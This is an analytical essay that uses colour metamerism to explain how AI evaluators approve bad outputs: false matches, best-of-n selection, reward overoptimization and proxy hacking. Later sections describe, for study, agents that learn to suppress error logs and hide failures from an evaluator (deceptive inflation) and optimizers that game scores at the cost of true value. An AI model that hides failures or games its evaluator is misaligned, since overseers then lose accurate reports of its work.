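The best program with a score of 0.9 must have some polish. With q and r both at 1, it would score only 0.7 without polish, so the other 0.2 has to come from p.

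As with greys, the range of possible values is widest in the middle. It spans two-thirds of the scale for every score from 0.3 to 0.7, then narrows to a single point at 0 and at 1. The final narrowing near the top is quick. A program that scores 0.9 may still fail on every rare case, while one that scores 0.95 must be worth at least 0.75. But if the review left out rare cases, a program with a perfect score could be worth as little as 0.5.

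Under the formula, not knowing r creates uncertainty spanning 5/12 of the scale, and not knowing p adds another 1/4. If the reviewer reported X's polish separately, X's range would narrow from 0.32–0.98 to 0.47–0.88.

A program with a much higher score can still be worth less. A program with q = 0.17, perfect rare-case quality and no polish scores 0.2 and is worth 0.58, while a program that scores 0.9 can be worth as little as 0.5. M is therefore hackable as a proxy for V.

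### When the range is too wide

These ranges assume that every combination of features is possible, just as the mismatch body includes surfaces that no dye could produce. Real programs may be more limited. Suppose a program's quality on rare cases is always at least half its quality on common cases and never exceeds it. The range for a score of 0.68 then narrows from 0.32–0.98 to 0.44–0.97. Most of the narrowing is at the lower end, because the rule excludes programs that handle common cases fairly well and fail on all the rare ones. Anyone who relies on the narrower range needs some reason to think the rule will also hold for future programs.

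The values inside a range also may not all occur. Mixing two surfaces gives a surface in between, but no outcome lies halfway between an agent that stopped and one that hid a failure. The verdict of −2 is compatible with true values of 1 and −5, but with no value between them. The ends of the range still give the best and worst cases, but they no longer determine which values in between can occur.

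Nor does the range predict what an optimizer will find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest possible gap between a proxy and the true reward from the gap that a system actually meets while optimizing the proxy. In the software example, the score exceeds the true value by at most 0.4, for a program with q = 1, r = 0 and p = 1. An optimizer that stopped there would have a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5. One that went on to a perfect score would have to fix the rare cases too, and the gap would disappear. (Subtracting V from M makes sense only because both use the same scale from 0 to 1.)

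### What a pass mark does

The problem can also arise when two outcomes match only approximately. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* points out that surfaces with similar colours under one light can also differ widely in colour under another. Many verdicts are much coarser than a numerical score and are designed to put very different outcomes in the same category.

Suppose the reviewer approves every program that scores at least 0.65 and reports nothing else. The worst approved program has perfect polish, fails on all rare cases and has q = 0.58. It scores exactly 0.65 and is worth 5/6 × 0.65 − 1/4 = 0.29. The best approved program is worth 1, so the value of an approved program can range from 0.29 to 1.

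Reporting only "approved" instead of a score loses little information about a program that barely passes, since a score of 0.65 would still have left a range of 0.29 to 0.96. The most information is lost about the best programs, because a score of 1 would have proved that the program was perfect, while "approved" guarantees only that it is worth at least 0.29.

Rejection is just as uninformative, because rejected programs can be worth anything from 0 to just under 0.96. A program worth between 0.29 and 0.96 could therefore get either verdict.

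A higher pass mark guarantees a higher minimum value among approved programs, but it also rejects some good ones. The reviewer has to set the mark at 0.9 to ensure that every approved program is worth at least 0.5, and at 0.96 to ensure 0.8. A program that works perfectly and has no polish scores only 0.7, so a reviewer with a pass mark of 0.9 would reject it and approve a highly polished program that fails on every rare case.

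## How often false matches arise by chance, and how selection changes that

The worst program that could get a given score may be one that nobody would write. So an evaluator deciding how far to trust a verdict also needs to know how often outcomes that look good are bad. Colour scientists have counted the corresponding cases in images of real places.

### Counting matches in natural scenes

Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, used 50 images of woods, fields, rocks and buildings in the Minho region of Portugal. Each pixel recorded a whole spectrum, from which they estimated the reflectance at that point. They drew 3,000 pixels at random from each image, giving about 4.5 million pairs per image. They calculated how each pair would look under two kinds of daylight, the bluish light typical of the northern sky and the yellowish light typical of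 the setting sun. No two pixels produced exactly the same colour signal, so they counted a pair as matching if the difference was too small to see.

In a typical scene of mostly vegetation, about 1,200 of the 4.5 million pairs matched in the bluish light, and about 760 of those looked different in the yellowish light. That is 0.017% of all pairs but 65% of the pairs that matched. Many of the differences were slight, and only about 50 pairs, or 4% of those that matched, differed by at least four times the smallest visible difference. Across their scenes and criteria, Foster and colleagues give rounded frequencies for such false matches of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ among all pairs and 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ among pairs that match at first, though barely visible differences are more common than that.

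The unconditional frequency is the share of all pairs that are false matches, and the conditional frequency is the share of matching pairs that are. The unconditional frequency equals the conditional frequency times the frequency of matches, and it is low mainly because few pairs match at all. It suits someone about to pick two surfaces at random. Someone who has already seen two surfaces match needs the conditional frequency, because the millions of pairs that never matched are no longer relevant. Foster and colleagues point out that an observer can safely assume that two surfaces that look different now will not match later, but not that two matching surfaces will keep matching.

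An evaluator who has just approved something is in the same position and needs to know what share of approved outcomes are bad. That share can be large even if very few of all possible outcomes are both bad and convincing.

In 2025, Foster repeated the count with real changes of light, using 18 outdoor scenes, each recorded twice, 1 to 15 minutes apart, and 500 million random pairs per scene. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ of all pairs matched at first and differed later. In a typical scene, 63% of the pairs that matched at first later differed visibly, and 6% differed by four times the threshold. In four scenes with longer series of images, the frequency of visible differences rose from 34% after a minute to 62% after an hour and 76% after four hours.

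The 63% overstates how often a match conceals a difference between the surfaces themselves, because most of these mismatches arose when shadows moved or the sun struck surfaces at new angles. When Foster simulated a change in the spectrum of daylight alone, the typical share of matching pairs that became visibly different fell from 63% to 26%, and the share that became very different fell from 6% to 0.016%. (The 2006 study found more mismatches for the same change of daylight, but it used other scenes and another measure of colour difference.) Outdoors, two patches of the same wall can match until a shadow covers one of them. Similarly, two equally good programs can get different scores because the second reviewer happened to test one of them harder.

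Matches are also more common when the observer can detect less. Morimoto and colleagues compared about 203 million pairs of measured reflectances and found that 6 in 100,000 matched at some tilt for normal colour vision. Matches were 14 to 21 times as common for simulated observers with two classes of cone instead of three, depending on which class was missing. One might expect a similar increase if a reviewer stopped checking one of a few important features.

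Estimating the frequency of false matches may not require comparing every pair. Feng and Foster (2012), in *Predicting frequency of metamerism in natural scenes by entropy of colors*, predicted it from the entropy of a scene's colours, a measure of how widely they are spread. Entropy under the first daylight was enough to predict how often small mismatches occurred, but not extreme ones. If evaluation is similar, the spread of scores in an ordinary review might indicate how common mild false matches are, but not the worst ones.

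### Measured surfaces and constructed ones

Zhang and colleagues studied how far apart the colours of matching surfaces can move when the light changes, rather than how often they separate. They collected 25,303,486 distinct reflectances from sources including foliage, faces, food, textiles and paintings. For each paper in the Munsell collection, they found the reflectances that matched it under a first light, relit them with D65 daylight, and calculated the volume of the smallest convex body containing the resulting colour signals. They compared this with the volume of the theoretical mismatch body, which allows for every possible surface. The table gives average volumes for six of their ten changes of light.

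| First light | Its colour | All possible surfaces | Measured surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten bulb (A) | Yellowish | 140 | 18 |
| Phone LED (LED1) | Yellowish | 1,459 | 22 |
| Fluorescent lamp (F4) | Yellowish | 6,522 | 105 |
| Daylight (D50) | Near white | 5 | 5 |
| Fluorescent lamp (F8) | Near white | 60 | 7 |
| Phone LED (LED2) | Near white | 1,913 | 20 |

The three yellowish lights have nearly the same colour, yet the theoretical volume for the fluorescent lamp is 47 times that for the tungsten bulb. The type of lamp matters more than its apparent colour, because lights that look alike can have very different spectra. Reviews can also seem more alike than they are. Two sets of tests with the same average pass rate may give very different weight to rare cases, so a program may not do equally well on both.

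Zhang and colleagues took the cube root of each volume as a rough diameter and fitted a line across the ten changes of light. The slope was 0.15, so they describe the real bodies as having 15% of the theoretical diameter. The ratio varies a lot between lamps. Cube roots of the average volumes in the table give about 25% for the yellowish fluorescent lamp and 50% for the tungsten bulb.

This is partly because Zhang and colleagues accepted any measured surface within one unit of the target colour, since too few matched exactly. A ball with a radius of one unit has a volume of 4.2, so this tolerance may account for most of the volume of 5 for measured surfaces under D50. The tolerance also enlarges small bodies proportionally more than large ones.

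In other respects the measured bodies are probably too small. Adding another reflectance can only enlarge a body or leave it unchanged, and the measurements smooth out fine detail in the spectra. *Colors and Things* calls existing databases "hugely insufficient" for finding representative sets of metamers. Even so, measured surfaces fall far short of the theoretical extremes under most artificial lights. Those extremes involve all-or-nothing reflectances, which seldom occur in practice.

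Evaluators' errors may not be equally mild. Developers often choose an AI system's outputs because an evaluator approved of them, whereas nobody chose the measured surfaces for matching something under one lamp.

### Why rarity protects only against chance

One objection is that false matches are too rare in nature to matter. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* replies, for colour, that exact matches are only the limiting case, since a change of light can also make near matches less alike and very different colours more alike. But *Color constancy in real-world settings* gives the objection some support. Across the objects in its experiments, it found no significant correlation between the size of an object's mismatch body and how constant its colour looked as the light changed.

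In evaluation, the rarity of false matches protects someone who takes whatever comes, but not someone who searches for a match. Suppose a dyer compares a sample with 10,000 random surfaces. At the 2006 rate for vegetated scenes, about one match in 3,800 pairs, the dyer would find two or three matches on average. About 65% of those would visibly fail to match in the other daylight. False matches make up only 0.017% of all pairs, but the dyer discards every surface that doesn't match, so the 65% rate is the one that matters.

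An example with invented rates shows what this means for an evaluator. An AI system proposes solutions to a problem, and a reviewer approves every good one. The reviewer also approves bad lookalikes, which are 1 in 10,000 of all candidates, and rejects everything else. The probability that n independent candidates include at least one lookalike is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 0.01% chance of being a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% among 1,000 candidates and 63% among 10,000. Searches of this size are realistic. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples from language models for each of a set of mathematics problems. Correct answers were rare on many of the problems the models could solve.

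The chance that an approved candidate is bad depends on how common good ones are. The table shows what a reviewer would approve, on average, out of 100,000 candidates.

| Frequency of good candidates | Good ones approved | Bad lookalikes approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

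The reviewer is equally good at spotting bad work in every row. The task gets harder with each row, so good solutions become rarer while lookalikes stay just as common. The objection that false matches are rare holds for the easy task, where 1 approval in 1,000 is wrong, but not for the hardest, where about 10 in 11 are wrong.

Making more attempts at any one of these tasks raises the chance that the reviewer approves something, but not the chance that an approved candidate is good. On the hardest task, if the system keeps trying until the reviewer approves a candidate, that candidate has a 91% chance of being bad, however long the search took.

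*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same arithmetic in odds. The odds that an approved candidate is good equal the odds before the review multiplied by the evaluator's discrimination, which is the rate at which the evaluator approves good candidates divided by the rate for bad ones. The reviewer in the example has a discrimination of about 10,000, which turns odds of about 1 to 1,000 into 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 100,000 into only 1 to 10. Although this reviewer is wrong about only 1 bad candidate in 10,000, most of the candidates they approve will be bad if good candidates are rarer than that.

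The example assumes a pool of candidates with fixed rates of good candidates and lookalikes, but training on the verdict can change those rates.

### False matches among programs that pass their tests

Researchers can count false matches in software because they can check programs that pass one set of tests against a stricter standard. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two systems that repair software by trying many small changes, or patches, until one passes all the tests. They ran the systems on 24 real defects that at least one version of the search could fix correctly.

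For defects in programs other than PHP, the standard version of one system, SPR, found 2,558 patches that passed the tests within 12 hours per defect, but only 8 were correct. PHP had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the study, and 15 of its 197 passing patches were correct. Better tests removed many false matches, but 92% of the passing patches for PHP were still wrong.

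The systems did better than these proportions suggest because they did not try patches at random. The other system, Prophet, first tried patches that resembled successful human ones. With its standard search, the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of the 19 defects that the search could fix.

Searching more widely made the results worse. Outside PHP, the widest search space contained correct patches for 11 defects instead of 6, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 2 defects instead of 5. For 7 of the other 9, a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining 2, Prophet found no passing patch in the time allowed.

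Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many solutions to short programming tasks, then checked those that passed the standard tests with a much more thorough hidden set. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

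Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those that passed. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, because repeated sampling does not remove wrong solutions that pass. The share of wrong solutions among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts allowed. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the solutions that passed later came mostly from harder tasks, where false matches were more likely.

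The invented rates can reproduce this effect. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks, where 1 in 1,000 attempts gives a good solution, and 100 hard tasks, where 1 in 100,000 does. In both groups, 1 in 10,000 attempts gives a lookalike, and work on each task stops at the first approval. With up to 1,000 attempts per task, about 20% of the approved solutions are bad. With up to 10,000 attempts, 42% are bad, because many more of the hard tasks now have an approved solution.

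Stroebl and colleagues calculate that if a wrong solution costs four times as much as a right one is worth, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if the attempts cost nothing. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply for one Llama model but only gradually for two other families of models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

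For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. This figure is adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had accepted.

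Half is far more than most people would guess when a patch passes its tests, but the figure doesn't count only false matches. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but had poor style, which the tests weren't meant to detect. The AI systems also couldn't revise their patches after feedback, whereas human contributors usually can. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

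### When the evaluator also finds the task harder

The arithmetic so far assumes that the evaluator is equally reliable on hard and easy tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers and found that tasks harder to solve tended to be harder to judge. Some kinds of task were easier to judge than their difficulty suggested, including Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid against the rules.

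*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems but did not become consistently worse at spotting wrong ones. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was more likely to be wrong on hard problems. The judge had made such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

Rejecting good candidates raises the share of approvals that are bad. If the reviewer in the example approved only half of the good candidates, that share would rise from 9% to 17% when good candidates are 1 in 1,000, and from 91% to 95% when they are 1 in 100,000.

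A further check on approved candidates can bring the share back down. *Odds Law* proves that the discriminations of several evaluators multiply if their errors are independent. A second evaluator with a discrimination of only 100 would turn odds of 1 to 10 into 10 to 1. Because the first review discards nearly everything, the second can take much more work per candidate. For example, Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) applied an AI system to 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open, and used AI to narrow down the candidate solutions before human experts judged them. But if both evaluators miss the same thing, like two people watching the robot hand from the same camera, the second check barely changes the odds.

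## What an optimizer does with differences the evaluator cannot see

Random sampling produces false matches at a fixed rate. An optimizer changes that rate because it favours outcomes that get a better verdict, or the same verdict for less effort. The software example shows both pressures. The review score is M = 0.6q + 0.1r + 0.3p and the true value is V = 0.5q + 0.5r, where q is quality on common cases, r is quality on rare cases and p is polish.

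### Saving effort and moving it

Suppose one unit of any feature takes one unit of effort. Program X, with features (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), takes 2.0 units, and program Y, with features (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), takes 1.6. Both score 0.68. A developer who needs that score and wants to save effort will choose Y, which is worth 0.5, over X, which is worth 0.8.

Minimizing effort does not always produce the worst program with a given score. A unit of effort adds 0.6 points on common cases, 0.3 on polish and 0.1 on rare cases, so the easiest way to score 0.68 is to perfect the common cases and then add 0.27 units of polish. This takes 1.27 units of effort and gives a program worth 0.5, while the worst program with the same score is worth 0.32. But if polish took less than half as much effort as common-case quality, it would add the most points per unit of effort. The program that took the least effort would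 then have perfect polish and be the worst one with that score.

Suppose the developer has two units of effort and wants the highest possible score. The best choice is (1, 0, 1), which scores 0.9 and is worth 0.5. The same effort could have produced (1, 1, 0), which scores only 0.7 but is worth 1. Programs that score 0.9 can be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, so the developer's choice has the lowest value possible for its score. The reviewer can easily tell (1, 0, 1) from (1, 1, 0) and prefers the worse one. Exploitation therefore requires only a feature that counts for less in the verdict than it should, not an exact match.

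The same optimizer can help before it does harm. The table shows an optimizer that starts from a half-finished program, has a budget of two units of effort, and always makes the change that adds the most to the score per unit.

| Stage | Features (q, r, p) | Effort | Score M | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Perfects the common cases | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
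| Spends the remaining effort on polish | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Moves effort from rare cases to polish | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises, stalls and then falls back to where it began. Someone who checked the true value only during the first stage would conclude that the score was a good guide.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares reward design to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe.

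### A unique winner can still be a bad one

The boundary result from colour science seems somewhat reassuring. Colours on the edge of the colour solid have no metamers, and only a perfect program scores 1. If an optimizer reached that score, no worse program could match it.

With two units of effort, however, the limit is 0.9, and the developer can reach it only with (1, 0, 1). The boundary result still holds, since this program has no metamers among the programs that two units allow. But the result shows only that the top-scoring program is unique, not that it is good. This distinction doesn't arise for colours, because no reflectance is better than another.

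Uniqueness does give the reviewer some information. A reviewer who knows the budget can tell from a score of 0.9 that the program fails on every rare case.

A larger budget also helps. With 2.5 units, the top-scoring program has r = 0.5 and is worth 0.75, and with three units it is perfect. Once the developer has perfected everything that adds more to the score, the small weight on rare cases is enough reason to spend the remaining effort on them. If the review ignored rare cases completely, effort beyond two units would add nothing to the score, and the program's worth would stay at 0.5.

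That reassurance does not hold when the verdict is only pass or fail. With a pass mark of 0.65, many programs get the highest verdict, "approved", so the optimizer can look for the one that takes the least effort. That program handles common cases perfectly, has 0.17 of polish and has no quality on rare cases. It takes 1.17 units of effort and is worth 0.5. A developer could also reach the pass mark with no polish, by perfecting the common cases and raising rare-case quality to 0.5. That program would be worth 0.75 but would take 1.5 units.

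### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses up limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one its objective includes.

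Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this final state may not be bad, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when each attribute brings less and less extra benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, and if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, below any chosen level of well-being.

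"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of about 14.1 if an attribute cannot fall below zero. In the paper's simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

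The software review gives rare cases some weight, but with a budget of two units the optimizer still reduces their quality to zero. A small weight can therefore protect a feature no better than zero weight would. The loss here is limited because the features cannot fall below zero. Real software may have no such limit, since a rare failure could delete a customer's data.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In its main example, an agent can reach a goal with a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. If the proxy gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying at that step forever earns a higher average proxy reward than going on, even though the true reward for staying is negative.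 Polish could have a similar effect in the software review if reviewers came to value it for its own sake.

### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. It gets the same reward for a fully clean house as for one where only the kitchen is dirty, though the owner values the first at three points and the second at two. The reward is unhackable as long as the robot must make one fixed choice of rooms, but becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random.

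Suppose one robot cleans the whole house nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth. On average it scores 1.8 on the proxy and is worth 2.7. Another robot cleans the attic and bedroom every day but never the kitchen, so it scores 2 and is worth 2. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher. If the first robot cleaned every day, the two would only tie on the proxy.

The trick works for almost any evaluative metamers. If two policies have the same average score but different true values, mixing the better one with a little of a lower-scoring policy gives a mixture that scores slightly less than the worse policy but is still worth more. If both policies already have the lowest possible score, mixing the worse one with a little of a higher-scoring policy has the same effect. The software example works without chance, because reducing X's polish by 0.01 lowers its score to 0.677,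 which is below Y's.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost without randomness, are considered. But for a finite list of policies that don't all behave the same way, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

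Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict, because a single wrong ranking makes a proxy hackable even if no optimizer would ever come across it. For example, a reward for washing dishes would give no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that higher scores never mean lower value, but it doesn't show how often optimization does harm, or how much.

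### Hiding failures and paying for appearances

When an evaluator sees only part of what happened, the judged return G_obs can differ from the true return G. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which G_obs exceeds G the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. For any policy, the average judged return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation.

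Their Theorem 4.5 compares the truly best policy with one that training on the verdicts would select. Suppose each is suboptimal by the other's standard. The selected policy then looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, so the gap between its judged and true returns must be larger. There are only two ways for that gap to grow, and at least one must occur:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the selected policy looks better than the truly best one and increases the average overestimation.
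- **Overjustification:** the selected policy reduces the average underestimation, but at a cost in true value.

An AI system can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to deceive. Overjustification can look like a virtue because it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next steps.

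The theorem assumes that events fully determine the evidence and that the evaluator's beliefs do not change with the policy. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a learning algorithm that treats the evaluator as having seen everything, and training that finds the best policy under the learned scores. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator's choices follow a standard formula, under which they choose the option with the higher expected return more often. Lang and colleagues call this formula optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

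Both problems appear in the installation example, where a success is worth 11, stopping 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. The table gives average values for each policy. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA.

| Chance of success | Agent's policy | True value | Verdict at 50% suspicion | Verdict at 90% suspicion |
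|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, suppress errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. At 50% suspicion, training instead selects the policy that suppresses errors, because the evaluator gives a silent log −2 and a visible error −4. The evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, the evaluator gives a silent log −4.4, which is worse than a visible error, and training selects the policy that logs errors.

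The agent's behaviour switches at the level of suspicion where the evaluator rates a silent log and a visible error equally. If hiding a failure subtracts h extra points, that level is 5/(5 + h), or five in six for the one-point penalty used here. With a five-point penalty, a suspicion above one half would be enough. Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

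Suspicion can't fix the case where an attempt has a 10% chance of success. The best policy is to stop, but stopping always leaves a silent log. An attempt with errors suppressed leaves the same log when it fails and sometimes shows a success, so it always looks better than stopping. At 90% suspicion, the policy that logs errors looks better still. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and the outcome is 3.5 points worse than if the agent had stopped.

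In another example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The evaluator prefers normal logging, which records only errors, so an empty log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. If the evaluator is confident enough that an empty log means success, training selects an agent that skips the installation. Otherwise, it selects one that tries the installation and fills the log with unwanted detail. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and the extra detail carries a one-point penalty, the switch comes at 30% confidence, and no level of confidence produces an agent that installs NumPy with normal logging.

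### How far optimization can go before it does harm

The true values in these examples are known, but the effect is harder to measure in language models because human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller models' scores. They did this with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

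The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This pattern is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized system had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two systems give to possible answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-n was

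gain = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model benefited less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

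The fall in the gold score matters because random error alone would not normally cause it. Suppose the smaller model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Picking the output with the highest score then partly selects for noise that raised the score, so the output's gold score tends to be lower than the score it was picked for. But a higher score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires a different kind of noise or some other source of error. Systematically handling rare cases worse in exchange for more polish would be enough to cause one.

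The experiment measures how a reward model's scores differ from the gold model's, which doesn't tell us what human evaluators miss about the world. If the gold model also rewarded the wrong things, the measured decline began later than the real one, or the curve showed only part of the damage.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the results. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length, a known shortcut, did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, so other shortcuts evidently remained.

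More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log D, K)

where D is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original system. The data limit the gain because D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, and the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A developer should therefore let K grow in step with log D. A smaller K wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

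Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. When data are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a third, and doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 would take a trillion. The theory does not account for an error that all the comparisons share.

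Sometimes there is no early period in which optimization is safe. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon. By step 45, the model had moved very little from its starting point, with a logged KL divergence of less than 0.01, though such figures are hard to compare across studies because they may be calculated differently.

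*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (September 2026) helps explain how a small move can do so much damage. It compares training a language model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt, using an invented case with five possible outputs. Their true reward averages 0.31 before optimization. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. A flexible method representing weight training raises the average true reward to 0.67 before it drops to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. A more restricted method representing prompt revision ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the worst output.

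In the other version, the proxy overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of the total. The flexible method and selection do worse from the start, and the restricted method ends at 0.04. Restricting an optimizer helps when the proxy's errors are far from where the optimizer starts, but helps little when they are near it.

These are exact calculations, not experiments with language models. The paper also reports a real case in which an automatic process revised a prompt until the outputs used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at identifying defects stayed the same, so the optimization wasted effort without making the system worse at that task.

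### What holds optimization back

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the output must appear among the n draws to be selected. This limit holds even if the evaluator always prefers a bad lookalike to good work.

Developers can also penalize a system for moving far from a trusted model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within an interval of width w, a KL divergence of K from the trusted model can change the average error by at most w√(K/2). If w is 1, a divergence of 0.02 adds at most 0.1. The bound does not cover errors the trusted model already makes. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance than training without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

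Other penalties apply to what a system does rather than to the probabilities of its answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalizes a policy for differing from a baseline policy in how often it takes each action in each state. This might penalize a robot hand that spends its time in front of the camera, even if the video looks normal.

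Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest protecting whatever the objective leaves out. A rule against lowering rare-case quality would have stopped the software optimizer at the third stage in the table, with a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5. But someone has to know what needs protection, or find a way to limit changes in general.

They also consider a person who keeps updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, each step is an improvement until the attributes inside and outside the objective matter equally. If the robot might sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain in the objective, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

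Finally, honest work may be the easiest way to look good. In the software example, an optimizer that needs a score of 0.6 or less works only on common cases, and that work has real value. If the reviewer then tests rare cases more thoroughly, so that the score becomes 0.5q + 0.3r + 0.2p, the top-scoring program for two units of effort is (1, 1, 0), which works perfectly.

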